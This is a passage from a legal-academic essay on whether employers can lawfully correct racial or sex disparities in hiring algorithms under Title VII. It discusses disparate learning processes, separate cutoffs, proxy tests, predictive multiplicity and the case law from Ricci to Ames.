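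New York's experience suggests that Barocas and Selbst were wrong to think industry could not tolerate audits, although the city's law has been easy to avoid. Few employers seem to have published an audit in the law's first months, and many companies decided that its narrow definition of an automated tool did not cover them. Even auditors may leave that question open. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* expressly makes no finding on whether the law covers the audited system. At the federal level, employers will have one less reason to test if the EEOC withdraws its guidelines.

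Even a conscientious audit before use can miss a disparity. Kim argues that no design can guarantee a fair model, because much of the bias comes from workplaces and social conditions outside the code, so employers also have to watch what the model does in practice. A small sample can also hide a disparity. Suppose the employer tests its model on 100 past employees, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, and the model selects 18 and 6. It will later select at the same rates among 1,000 applicants, but in a sample of 100 the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, which chance could explain. A careful employer might reasonably go ahead and discover the disparity only after scoring real applicants, when Kennedy's permission to redesign no longer clearly covers a change to their results.

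## Using race or sex in training and in prediction

An employer that finds a disparity in time must still choose how to remove it. Separate cutoffs are simple, but they use race at the moment of decision, and section 703(l) forbids them for employment tests. For nearly two decades, computer scientists have worked on an alternative that uses race or sex to train a model but withholds it when the model scores applicants. If courts accept this, an employer could reduce a disparate impact without committing disparate treatment, and much of Barocas and Selbst's dilemma would disappear.

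### Disparate learning processes

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such a method a disparate learning process. Ordinary training takes the records of n past employees, each with recorded details x and an outcome y, and returns a rule d that predicts the outcome from x. A disparate learning process also takes each employee's group z, but the rule it returns still needs only x:

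Ordinary training: (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) → d(x)

Disparate learning process: (x₁, y₁, z₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ, zₙ) → d(x)

A fully group-aware method would return d(x, z), and the employer would have to enter each applicant's race to use it.

The earliest version started with a list of decision rules and removed those too closely tied to the protected attribute. Some later versions change the training examples, for instance by relabeling some of the disadvantaged group's rejections as acceptances. Others add a penalty for disparity between groups.

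The method is attractive because it seems to satisfy both doctrines. It narrows the gap between the groups without using anyone's race to score them. Even Lipton and colleagues, who criticize the method, say it fits well with what *Ricci* allows at the design stage.

Harned and Wallach, in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines*, give a detailed legal defence of letting a model use race in training but hiding it when the model scores people. They call this the "Goldilocks" solution and compare it with two alternatives. If an employer hides race from the model throughout, the model can still pick up race from proxies. If the employer lets the model use race throughout, the model itself is direct evidence of disparate treatment.

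Harned and Wallach defend the use of race in training by comparing it with an audit. When they wrote, federal rules required employers with 100 or more staff to report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC, and universities routinely recorded applicants' race to check their admissions for bias. In their view, a disparate learning process uses the same information for the same purpose, only earlier. The comparison justifies collecting the data better than it justifies the correction. An auditor who reports a gap doesn't change anyone's score, but a training procedure with a disparity penalty changes the model's weights, and therefore who gets the job, until the gap is small enough.

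Harned and Wallach's second argument concerns a plaintiff who has no direct evidence of discrimination. She would usually rely on *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), which requires her to show that the employer treated a similar person of another race better. If the employer then gives a legitimate reason, she must prove that the reason is a pretext. Harned and Wallach expect her to fail at this last step. The employer applied one model to everybody, so it did not depart from its own policy, and it fixed the model's parameters before scoring anyone, so it did not invent its reason afterwards. She could still challenge an implausible definition of fairness, and they accept that their defence depends on the employer having chosen a reasonable one.

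This may not help much against the 24 applicants from group A, who would hardly need circumstantial evidence. The training code has a column for race and a term that penalises racial gaps, and the engineers will have explained why in their emails. The parties will agree on the employer's purpose but argue over whether it means the employer rejected the 24 because of race. On the general reading of *Ricci* it might, even though the finished model never used anyone's race.

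### Why separate cutoffs are more accurate

Lipton and colleagues raise a different objection, that hiding the attribute makes the correction worse. Their main result is that when an employer wants the most accurate predictions possible while keeping the gap between two groups' selection rates, or the ratio of the rates, within some limit, the best rule is always a separate cutoff for each group.

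The proof is short. Let p(x, z) be the probability that an applicant with details x from group z will be a good employee. Let d be 1 if the rule selects the applicant and 0 if it does not. The rule's expected accuracy is then

accuracy = constant + 2 · E[d · (p − ½)]

where the constant is the same for every rule. Selecting a person raises accuracy if p is above one half, and raises it more the higher p is. Now fix the share of each group that the employer will select. All that remains is to decide whom to select within each group, and the most accurate choice is to take the people with the highest p. That amounts to one cutoff for group A and another for group B. Any other rule with the same shares must pass over somebody for a person in the same group with a lower p, and every such swap costs accuracy. A disparate learning process can therefore do as well as separate cutoffs only by selecting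 the same people.

If the employer wants 156 people from group A and 84 from group B, separate cutoffs give it the best 156 and the best 84. A model that ignores group membership might reach the same totals but reject the applicant who ranks 80th in B and accept the one who ranks 100th, because the lower-ranked applicant lives in a neighbourhood where most residents belong to B. If their chances of doing well are 0.62 and 0.55, this choice lowers the expected number of good employees by 0.07 without giving group B any more jobs.

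Separate cutoffs have two other advantages that a blind model does not guarantee. They preserve the ranking within each group, and an employer can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place the uncorrected model would have given them.

The theorem assumes that the employer knows p, but in practice the employer has only an estimate, which may be poor for a group with few records. "Accuracy" also means agreement with recorded outcomes, which may be biased. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that their result does not directly cover other definitions of fairness, such as equal opportunity for qualified people in each group.

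### When the other variables reveal the group

Suppose an applicant's details, x, determine their group, z, exactly, so that z = g(x) for some function g. Any rule that uses the group, f(x, z), can then be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which uses only x. A flexible enough training procedure could therefore reproduce the two separate cutoffs in a model that has no input for race. Lipton and colleagues argue that this model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses race openly, since the two make identical decisions.

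They think it unlikely that other variables encode group membership exactly. Partial encoding is common, however, and the method depends on it, because a blind model can favour a group only through variables that carry some information about membership. This also gives engineers a bad incentive to add variables that predict race but not performance, since such variables make the parity target easier to meet.

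To show what partial encoding can do, Lipton and colleagues invented 2,000 applicants, about half of them women. The men had an average of 11 years' work experience and the women had 5. Past hiring had depended only on experience, and an applicant with about ten years had an even chance of being hired. The women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. (The published formulas give the longer hair to the more experienced group, which contradicts the text and is apparently a mistake.) The researchers trained the models on 70% of the cases and tested them on the rest.

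An ordinary model predicted the hiring decisions with an accuracy of 0.96 and selected women at 26% of the men's rate. A disparate learning process raised that ratio to 105% by favoring long hair, but cut accuracy to 0.74. It rejected several women with 12 or more years' experience, whom the ordinary model would have hired, because their hair was short, and it selected several long-haired men whose experience would not have qualified them.

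Most of the lost accuracy comes from requiring equal hiring rates. A calculation from the published formulas suggests that separate cutoffs for men and women with equal hiring rates would have had an accuracy of about 0.80, so blindness to sex accounts for only about six of the 22 points lost. The more serious problem is that the blind model turned away some of the most experienced women for looking like men, whereas separate cutoffs would have hired them.

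One of those women might compare herself with Ann Hopkins, whose firm refused her a partnership partly because colleagues thought she was too masculine. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court treated that kind of stereotyping as evidence of sex discrimination. The comparison is imperfect because the model also gives lower scores to short-haired men. She might do better to argue that the employer used hair length as a stand-in for sex.

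### Results on real records

Because no employer would knowingly use hair length in a hiring model, Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates. To imitate past bias, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections and trained models on the altered records. The remaining variables, such as country of origin and research interests, only weakly predicted an applicant's sex.

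The ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The disparate learning process raised this to at most 77.6%, still short of the four-fifths guideline. Separate cutoffs for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and almost full parity with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. The disparate learning process, which did not use sex in its predictions, also changed 43 people's results from acceptance to rejection, including five women whose other details were more typical of men. That is a small number among roughly 4,500 test cases, but the correction was meant to help women.

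They then repeated the comparison on five public datasets. Each ratio below is the protected group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's rate.

| Prediction | Protected attribute | Ordinary model | Disparate learning process | Accuracy, before and after | Separate cutoffs at the same accuracy as the blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 31% | 29% | 0.85, 0.85 | 53% |
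| Customer subscribes | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 0.89, 0.89 | 100% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 0.82, 0.74 | 100% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 0.87, 0.86 | 100% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 0.80, 0.79 | 100% |

On the income and credit data, the blind method slightly widened the gap it was supposed to close, but it worked well on the two sets of customer records. All five rows use the same method, which only approximates the best blind rule. A better algorithm might perform closer to separate cutoffs, but the theorem shows that it could not outperform them. None of the datasets involves race or hiring, and in three of them a positive prediction means something unwelcome, such as a default. The results are therefore better evidence of the trade-off than of how often a blind hiring model would harm the people it was meant to help.

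The law therefore pushes employers towards the less accurate correction, because separate cutoffs carry the greater legal risk.

### Whether a blind model can be disparate treatment

Many technical papers define disparate treatment as using the protected attribute to make a decision. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, object that this is not the legal concept. A court asks whether the decision-maker acted with discriminatory intent, and an algorithm has no intent. On their account, whether a model uses race as an input does not determine whether there was disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues avoid the same confusion by calling the technical property "treatment parity", and they warn that a model with treatment parity may still break the law.

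An employer that knowingly enters each applicant's race into a scoring formula has acted deliberately, even if its motive is kind, and using a computer to calculate the scores is no defence. Xiang and Raji are right that the inquiry concerns people, but the formula is still relevant because people chose it.

In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to protect housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they did not use protected attributes or close proxies for them. According to Xiang (2022), this would have been the first regulatory definition of algorithmic discrimination in the United States, but the department removed the language on algorithms from its final rule. Xiang and Raji had criticised the proposal on statistical grounds, because a model can cause a disparity without using those variables.

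*Race-Aware Algorithms* gives an example to show that a method's legality does not depend only on whether it uses race in training or in prediction. Suppose an employer uses data on race to find the closest proxies for a group it dislikes, then trains a model to exclude anyone who matches them. This is technically a disparate learning process, because the finished model never uses race, but it is also plainly intentional discrimination.

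Kim thinks the law is unsettled when an employer aims to remove a disparity. She sees little risk for an engineer who finds that a model relies on irrelevant high-school activities and removes them. She is less sure about software that automatically deletes variables or adjusts the model until the disparity is acceptable. An employer's position is stronger the more it can give substantive reasons for each change and the less it seems to want proportional results for their own sake. Explaining only that λ = 0.4 produced a ratio of 0.81 does not give a substantive reason.

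The hair-length model would fail even on Harned and Wallach's account. In a footnote, they make an exception for variables that are irrelevant to the job and serve as proxies for race. An employer that distinguishes applicants by such variables has used race in two steps instead of one, and would have to defend its model as affirmative action. They therefore warn against putting every available variable into a disparate learning process.

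That advice deals with irrelevant variables but not with relevant ones that carry too much weight. A career break might predict an applicant's performance only weakly but her sex strongly. A penalty could reverse its effect, making the model reward career breaks because women have more of them. Someone checking the list of variables would not notice the problem unless they also compared the weights with those of a model trained without the penalty.

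### A proposed test for proxies

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, argues that the law has no clear test for proxies and proposes one that mostly leaves intent aside. Under this test, knowingly using a variable should count as disparate treatment if it is a perfect or nearly perfect substitute for race and other variables would serve the purpose as well. In other cases, a court should compare models. If two achieve a lawful goal equally well, the employer should use the one with less "proxy power", in which race indirectly explains less of the outcome.

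Fagan gives the example of an employer that must hire 100 people. When its model includes each applicant's undergraduate subject, it recommends 60 men and 40 women. Without that variable, it recommends 50 of each, and the projected increase in profit is $20 million either way. The employer should drop the variable because it increases the disparity but not the projected profit.

Fagan suggests measuring proxy power with R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of variables explains. If a lender's variables explain 65% of the variation in loan repayment, and adding race raises this to 70%, the model's proxy power for race is 5%. Fagan warns that the measure can be inaccurate, but a more basic fault is that it can be zero for a perfect proxy. He imagines a bank that predicts defaults perfectly from a change of surname and the number of joint accounts, which matter only because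 they reveal a divorce. Adding marital status leaves R² at 100%, so by this measure the two variables have no proxy power, even though they predict default only by standing in for marital status.

A court could ask whether the model would predict as well without the disputed variable. Hair length would clearly fail this test. For employers, the test is close to the existing rule on less discriminatory alternatives. Treating the knowing use of a strong proxy as disparate treatment would be a bigger change. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts preference for veterans in public jobs, although at least 98% of the veterans were men, because the state had not adopted it to disadvantage women. *Feeney* is less helpful to an employer that chooses a variable because of its racial effect.

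Fagan also discusses a method by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor that removes the effect of proxies without aiming at any ratio. Suppose supervisors' ratings depend on years of experience x and, unfairly, on whether an employee belongs to group A (z = 1):

rating = 2x + 3z

Suppose also that each extra year of experience is associated with a 0.1 higher probability of belonging to A. If the engineer leaves z out, the model gives experience a weight of 2 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.3, and the extra 0.3 rewards people for resembling group A. If the engineer includes z in training, the weight on experience is 2. The employer then scores everyone using the same value of z.

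This is also a disparate learning process, and probably the easiest kind to defend, because the employer can justify the weight on experience without mentioning a racial target. But real differences in experience remain, so it may not raise the ratio to 0.8. Fagan also notes research showing that it often works properly only if the protected attribute is independent of the other predictors. The attribute is seldom independent of them in hiring data.

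### Using race or sex to predict more accurately

A model can also use race or sex only to improve accuracy, with no target for either group's selection rate. *Race-Aware Algorithms* gives an example from criminal justice, where unstable housing might predict reoffending less well for minority defendants than for white ones. A model with a single weight for housing would then overstate the risk for black defendants without stable homes. Including each defendant's race as an input would let the model give housing the right weight for each group.

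A similar example in hiring might involve commuting distance. Suppose a model predicts how likely an applicant is to stay, and was trained mostly on employees from A, who drive to work. It starts each applicant at 80 points and deducts half a point per mile. Employees from B mostly live along a direct railway line, so distance matters less to them, and a model trained only on their records would start at 70 and deduct a tenth of a point per mile.

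| Applicant | One formula for everyone | Separate formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 5 miles away | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Group A, 40 miles away | 60 | 60 |
| Group B, 5 miles away | 77.5 | 69.5 |
| Group B, 40 miles away | 60 | 66 |

Kim argues that including race in this way need not be disparate treatment, because the model does not aim at a fixed proportion or move everyone in a group in the same direction. Here the distant applicant from B gains six points and the nearby one loses eight. Nobody could say in advance which race would do better overall.

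Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, likewise argues that the law restricts designers less than many of them assume, and that their caution makes algorithms less fair and accurate than they could be. Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, explain that she distinguishes separate thresholds from separate "tracks". Separate thresholds mean that two people with the same risk score get different treatment. An algorithm with separate tracks uses race to decide how to assess other facts about a person, then applies the same threshold to everyone. Hellman holds that separate tracks are not disparate treatment.

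Separate thresholds move places from one group to the other, while better predictions can in principle help both. But the claim that distance matters less for B is still a generalisation about a racial group, and it changes individual scores. The applicant from A who lives 40 miles away would have scored six points more as a member of B, and the applicant from B who lives nearby would have scored eight points more as a member of A. Each can say that the employer marked them down because of race. If the score counts as a test, section 703(l) very probably bars the separate formulas anyway.

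The hardest precedent for Kim and Hellman is *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1978. The department's mortality tables showed that its female employees would live a few years longer on average than the men and so collect more pension payments. It therefore charged the women more for the same monthly pension, 15% more according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Women's greater longevity raises equality issue*.

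The department lost, although its generalisation was true and it had no wish to harm women. Justice Stevens reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that many women would not live as long as the average man. Making each woman pay more than she would have paid as a man was enough to violate the statute. Five years later, in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) applied the same principle to a retirement plan that took equal contributions from men and women but paid women smaller monthly benefits.

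Kim and Hellman could reply that the Los Angeles department used sex alone to predict a long life and charged every woman more, while separate tracks use race only to interpret other evidence and leave some members of each group better off. The distinction is fair, but Stevens's reasoning does not seem to depend on it. He compared what one woman paid with what she would have paid as a man, and the commuting formulas fail the same comparison. *Bauer v. Lynch*, the FBI push-up case, is more favourable to separate tracks, but it concerned physiological differences.

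Courts have been more tolerant outside employment. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that takes account of sex when estimating the risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis argued that its use at his sentencing denied him due process. The court disagreed, because men and women reoffend at different rates and including sex made the scores more accurate. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing him. This would have been hard for Loomis to prove, since the developer treated the tool's weights as a trade secret.

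The court in *Loomis* accepted the kind of justification rejected in *Manhart*, but the decision gives an employer little support because Loomis brought a due process claim, not a claim under Title VII or the Equal Protection Clause. A government agency also cannot safely rely on the decision to justify using race, because under the Constitution courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications and a less demanding test to classifications by sex.

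Kim's best answer to *Manhart* concerns causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Gorsuch suggested testing for discrimination by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Kim thinks courts should not apply this test by switching the race entered into a finished model. The designers make the choices, so a court should ask what would have happened to the applicant if they had decided not to use race at all. They would have built a different model, which might also have rejected the applicant. In *Manhart* the alternative was obvious, because the department would have charged everyone the same rate. With a hiring model there may be no single alternative, because several equally accurate models can give different results for the same person.

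## Whether a corrected model takes anything from anyone

The 24 applicants from group A who were on the employer's first list but not its second will say that they lost jobs because of the correction. This assumes that the first list was the proper one, but Kim's answer to *Manhart* implies that there was no proper list. If she is right, the 24 lost only what they had gained from an earlier, partly arbitrary choice of model.

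### Two models that are right equally often

Suppose an employer wants to hire people who will stay for two years. It has records of 100 past employees, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, and knows only whether each had a degree and whether each had previous experience. Employees with just one of the two stayed. Those with neither struggled and left, and those with both left for better jobs.

| Past employees | From A | From B | Stayed? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
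|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree only | 20 | 5 | Yes | Selects | Rejects |
| Experience only | 15 | 10 | Yes | Rejects | Selects |
| Both | 13 | 12 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| Neither | 12 | 13 | No | Rejects | Rejects |

Model 1 adds a point for a degree, subtracts one for experience and selects anyone who scores above zero. Model 2 adds a point for experience, subtracts one for a degree and uses the same cutoff. Each classifies 75 of the 100 people correctly, and no other model with one weight for each fact and a single cutoff can do better. But Model 1 selects 33% of A and 12.5% of B, a ratio of 0.38, while Model 2 selects 25% of each.

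If the employer switches from Model 1 to Model 2, the results change for 50 people. Twenty-five lose their places, 20 from A and five from B, and 25 gain places, 15 from A and 10 from B. Overall, five places move from A to B, though most of the people who gain are from A. Those who lose can fairly say that they would have kept their places under Model 1, but the people who replaced them can say the same about Model 2.

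The example adapts one by Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. They use that term when several models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. If the model in use has an error rate of R, and the employer would accept any model with an error rate up to R + ε, then switching to another acceptable model can change at most this share of the results:

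2R + ε

Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong about that person, so the disagreements cannot outnumber the two models' errors combined. In the table, the error rate R is 0.25 and the tolerated increase in error ε is zero, so the limit is 50%, and the switch reaches it. If a model were wrong 5% of the time and the employer tolerated one more percentage point of error, the limit would be 11%. The argument from multiplicity is therefore weakest for very accurate models, which are also the hardest to correct lawfully under *Ricci*.

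An engineer could break the tie in the table with a model that used the combination of degree and experience, which would be right about all 100 people. Real records rarely allow a perfect model. Marx and colleagues fitted simple models to ProPublica's records of defendants scored by COMPAS, the tool in *Loomis*, to predict who would reoffend. A model 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about more than 17% of the defendants. Across all the models within that margin, the predictions for 44% of the defendants depended on which model was chosen.

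### Removing one person from the training data

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, looked for a more arbitrary kind of disagreement. They trained a neural network, removed one person from the training data, trained it again and counted how many other people's predictions changed. Training normally includes random steps, so they fixed these so that the missing person was the only difference.

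In one test, the network used US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It predicted with 0.87 confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree did. When one man was left out of the training data, a 39-year-old service worker who had left school after the 11th grade, it predicted that she did not. The two had no obvious connection, and removing him changed 603 predictions in all, about 2% of the dataset.

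Black and Fredrikson repeated the test 100 times, removing a different person each time, and every removal changed somebody else's prediction. Predictions changed at least once for about 10% of people in the census data and about 7% in a German credit dataset. Greater accuracy didn't reliably make the predictions more stable.

An applicant whose place depended on whether a stranger's file was in the training data can hardly claim to have earned it. But these figures also mean about nine in ten people in the census data kept the same prediction throughout, and most of the predictions that changed were ones the network had made with low confidence. Multiplicity weakens the claim of someone just above the cutoff much more than that of someone whom almost every good model would select. With separate cutoffs, the 24 would be the lowest scorers on the original list, so probably many of them would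 have the weaker claim.

### Kim's argument about causation

In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim turns this instability into a legal argument. It has four steps:

1. A plaintiff alleging disparate treatment must show that race caused the rejection.
2. People make the decision, so a court should compare the result with what would have happened if the designers had not considered race.
3. No single model answers that question.
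4. Showing only that the correction lowered the plaintiff's chances is not enough.

The statute supports the first step. The second step is Kim's reading of *Bostock*, under which a court may not simply switch the race entered for the plaintiff and see whether the outcome changes.

For many corrected models, the method she rejects would help the employer more than her own would. A disparate learning process uses race only in training, so switching an applicant's race afterwards does not change the score, and the test shows no discrimination. An employer might argue that the statute requires this test because it refers to "such individual's race". *Ricci* is a serious obstacle to that argument. New Haven would probably still have discarded the results if any one of the white firefighters had been black, and one of the successful plaintiffs was Hispanic. The city acted because of the pattern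 in everyone's results, and the Supreme Court still found disparate treatment.

For the third step, Kim points to the many choices that engineers make even if they never think about race, such as the definition of a good employee, the dataset, the type of model and the random sample of records used for training. A different sample alone can change who gets the job. A plaintiff cannot simply remove race from this process and see what remains, because the designers might then have built any of many different models.

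The plaintiff's best reply is that his chances were better before the correction. Kim answers that nobody could calculate those chances across every plausible model, and that a correction does not necessarily hurt everyone in a group. In the table, 15 people from group A benefit from the correction. She also compares it to the wider recruitment in *Duffy*.

### Running the program without the correction

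Bent thinks causation would be easy to prove, at least in theory. Once the plaintiff gets access to the program and its data through the lawsuit, an expert can disable the lines of code that impose the fairness constraint and run the program again. If the plaintiff is rejected with the constraint but would be hired without it, he has an "unusually strong case". The main difficulty is starting the suit, because a rejected applicant seldom knows enough about the employer's software to do so.

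Bent imagines an employer with a finished program that contains one removable instruction about race, while Kim imagines designers who consider racial effects throughout and never build a version that ignores them. The employer with a thousand applicants is in Bent's situation, because it built an ordinary model, scored everyone and kept the list. The 24 are named on that first list, so they do not need to speculate about what the designers would otherwise have done.

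Even without such a list, an expert could partly make the calculation that Kim considers impossible by training the employer's own program 1,000 times with the penalty and 1,000 times without it, using different random samples. This would not cover every model that anyone might have built. Suppose an applicant is selected in 700 of the runs without the penalty and 400 of the runs with it. Civil plaintiffs normally have to prove their case on the balance of probabilities. This applicant would probably have got the job without the penalty, while one selected in only 300 of the runs without it probably would not have. No court seems to have considered evidence of this kind, and the employer could object that its engineers might have changed other parts of the program too.

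The plaintiff can also sue under Title VII's motivating-factor rule, which covers "any employment practice". An employer that loses under this rule can avoid damages and an order to hire the plaintiff by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can still declare that the employer broke the law, forbid it to continue and award legal fees.

Under this provision, the uncertainty that Kim relies on hurts the employer instead of the plaintiff. A plaintiff who has to prove that race made the difference loses when nobody can say which model the employer would otherwise have used. But once he has shown that race was a motivating factor, the employer has to prove what it would have done, and it faces the same difficulty. Kim can still answer that race motivated the model's design, not the decision about this applicant. That answer may not be enough, because adopting a hiring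 model is easy to describe as an employment practice.

### Choosing a model because of its racial results

The hardest case for both sides is an employer that has two equally accurate models, Model 1 and Model 2, before it hires anyone. Suppose it picks Model 2 because its racial disparity is smaller, when it would otherwise have tossed a coin. An applicant with only a degree, whom Model 1 would select and Model 2 would not, has gone from an even chance of selection to none. On Kim's account he has no claim, because he had no right to Model 1 and the employer never considered his race when it rejected him.

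But if the employer had picked Model 1 because it selected fewer people from B, an applicant from B with only experience would also have gone from an even chance to none. He could not prove that the coin would have favoured him either, yet the employer would clearly have discriminated. Kim agrees that the causal connection "seems clear" where designers intend to exclude a racial group or aim at a fixed numerical share.

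So the existence of several good models cannot by itself break the causal link. It defeats the claim that there was a single correct list, but it doesn't protect an employer who chose between lists for a bad reason. In both versions of the example, the racial results determined the choice of model, so they look like a motivating factor in the ordinary sense of the words. Any difference between the two employers must therefore lie in their purpose.

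The employer that picked Model 2 will say that it meant to remove a barrier that served no business need, and that any loss to group A was a side effect. This argument has some support in *Feeney*, where the Supreme Court distinguished acting because of a harm to a group from acting in spite of it. An opponent will answer that when the number of places is fixed, raising B's share and lowering A's are the same act. Both descriptions are accurate, and courts would probably choose between them according to how broadly they read *Ricci*. The employer's description is most convincing when Model 2 predicts as well as the first model. If the employer accepts worse predictions to reduce the disparity, it is harder to argue that the first model's barrier was unnecessary.

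### *Muldrow* and *Ames*

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it easier in other respects for displaced applicants to sue. In *Muldrow* (2024), a police sergeant claimed that her department had transferred her out of its intelligence division because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost a regular weekday schedule and the use of an unmarked car. The lower courts considered these losses too minor. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Kagan, held that any harm counts if it affects an identifiable term or condition of employment.

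This makes little difference to the 24 applicants, because the statute expressly lists refusal to hire. It matters more to existing employees whom a corrected model ranks lower for training or better shifts.

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said that her employer had passed her over for promotion and then demoted her, giving both jobs to gay colleagues. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected her claim because she belonged to a majority group and had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously held, in an opinion by Justice Jackson, that Title VII does not require majority-group plaintiffs to meet this extra requirement.

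Several appeals courts had used that rule, including the Eighth Circuit, which decided *Duffy*. Removing the rule mainly helps plaintiffs who have only indirect evidence, such as a white applicant who suspects that a vendor has secretly adjusted its software. The 24 would have the employer's code and emails, so they would have little need for this help. Neither decision relaxed the requirement that race caused the harm.

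### A duty to search

Kim and several colleagues now want the law to require employers to use this freedom of choice. Their paper, *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024), argues that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller one almost always exists. Engineers are unlikely to find it by accident, because each decision about data or design rules out some models before anyone has tested them. The paper therefore proposes that firms in employment, housing and credit should have a legal duty to search for such models.

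They propose two ways to impose the duty. A firm defending its model in a disparate impact case would have to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model. Regulators could also require the search directly. To comply, a firm would need ways to collect or estimate people's protected attributes, measure disparities before and after the model goes into use, search for alternatives and decide when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching.

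Employers currently have a reason not to search for a model with less disparate impact. If an employer finds one and rejects it, applicants can use the rejection as evidence at the third step of a disparate impact claim, which asks whether the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. An employer can avoid creating that evidence by never searching. Applicants can seldom do the search themselves, because they lack the data and the money.

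Black and colleagues also reply to the objection that searching for a less discriminatory model is itself disparate treatment. They argue that developers compare models on past cases, before anyone applies, and that the chosen model typically does not use race as an input. They add, as Kim had argued, that no applicant is entitled to a particular model. They accept that racial quotas are unlawful and that some newer techniques are legally uncertain. They do not want firms to aim for perfect balance or search indefinitely for the least discriminatory model.

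In a later article, Barocas and his co-authors suggest that worries about reducing racial impacts may come from "a misreading" of *Ricci*. That passage does not mention the 2016 essay, which did much to spread the worry. Selbst is not a co-author of the later article, though its authors thank him for comments.

The two positions are closer than they may appear. Black and colleagues' 2024 defence covers only a choice made "prior to implementation", a point Barocas and Selbst had already conceded in 2016. Neither position gives much legal support to an employer that changes its results after scoring people. They differ more in their factual assumptions. Barocas and Selbst thought that a general duty to audit was unworkable and that correcting a properly built model would unavoidably make it less accurate. Black and colleagues propose a duty that goes beyond auditing, and call the belief in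 an inevitable trade-off "descriptively inaccurate".

If they are right, employers should have a strong basis in evidence more often than Barocas and Selbst predicted in 2016, because rejected applicants could more often win by pointing to a better model. Bent had doubted this, arguing that a fairness constraint necessarily reduces accuracy somewhat. That is nearly true on the training data, where a constrained model can at best match the most accurate unconstrained one, but the two may do equally well on new applicants. An employer still cannot rely on the general claim that better models almost always exist. New Haven lost partly because it could not show that any particular alternative was equally valid.

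### How far a search can go

Barocas has also helped work out the limits of such a search. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, begin with a rule that would satisfy a careless definition of the term. It selects exactly the past applicants who turned out well and every current applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but no employer could use it. A plaintiff with enough computing power could nearly always produce a less obvious version of the same kind of rule.

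They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected performance on people it has not yet scored. A court must be able to reasonably predict that the new algorithm will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller disparity. This prediction requires judgement, especially if the plaintiff proposes replacing a simple formula with a complex neural network, because complex models are more likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

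Suppose a firm tests two models, cannot tell them apart and picks one. A year of data on real applicants then shows that the other would have had a smaller disparity. If the plaintiff can use that year's data, the firm may be liable for something it could not have known when it chose. Laufer and colleagues would use only the earlier data to decide whether the firm did wrong, but all the data to decide what it should do next. They acknowledge a tension between judging past conduct and improving future decisions. A firm can also pick a model whose disparity looks small only on the data at hand, a practice that Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) named in *D-Hacking*.

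They also calculate when accuracy and equal selection rates must conflict. They measure a model's usefulness as

U = TPR − λ · FPR

where TPR is the share of good applicants that the model selects, FPR is the share of the others that it selects by mistake, and λ sets the cost of those mistakes. A perfect model has U = 1. If a larger share of A than of B would be good employees, a perfect model must select A at a higher rate. But some rule with equal rates is at least as useful as any model whose U is no higher than

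U* = 1 − min(n_A/n₊, λ · n_B/n₋) · (b_A − b_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and other applicants, and b_A and b_B are the shares of each group who would be good.

Suppose that 180 of the 600 applicants from A and 60 of the 400 from B would be good employees, and that λ is 1. Then U* is about 0.92. An ordinary model that filled the 240 places with 180 good applicants and 60 others would have a U of about 0.67. The gap is wide enough that, at least in theory, a rule with no disparity could be just as useful as the ordinary model.

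The formula assumes that the employer can vary the number of people it selects. The rule that reaches 0.92 selects 300 people, because it equalises the rates by adding 60 weaker applicants from B. With only 240 places, the employer would have to replace 36 good applicants from A with 36 weaker ones from B, and the threshold would fall to about 0.80, still well above 0.67. But the calculation also assumes that the employer knows in advance who will be good. Laufer and colleagues accept that a rule can exist mathematically even if an engineer could not find it.

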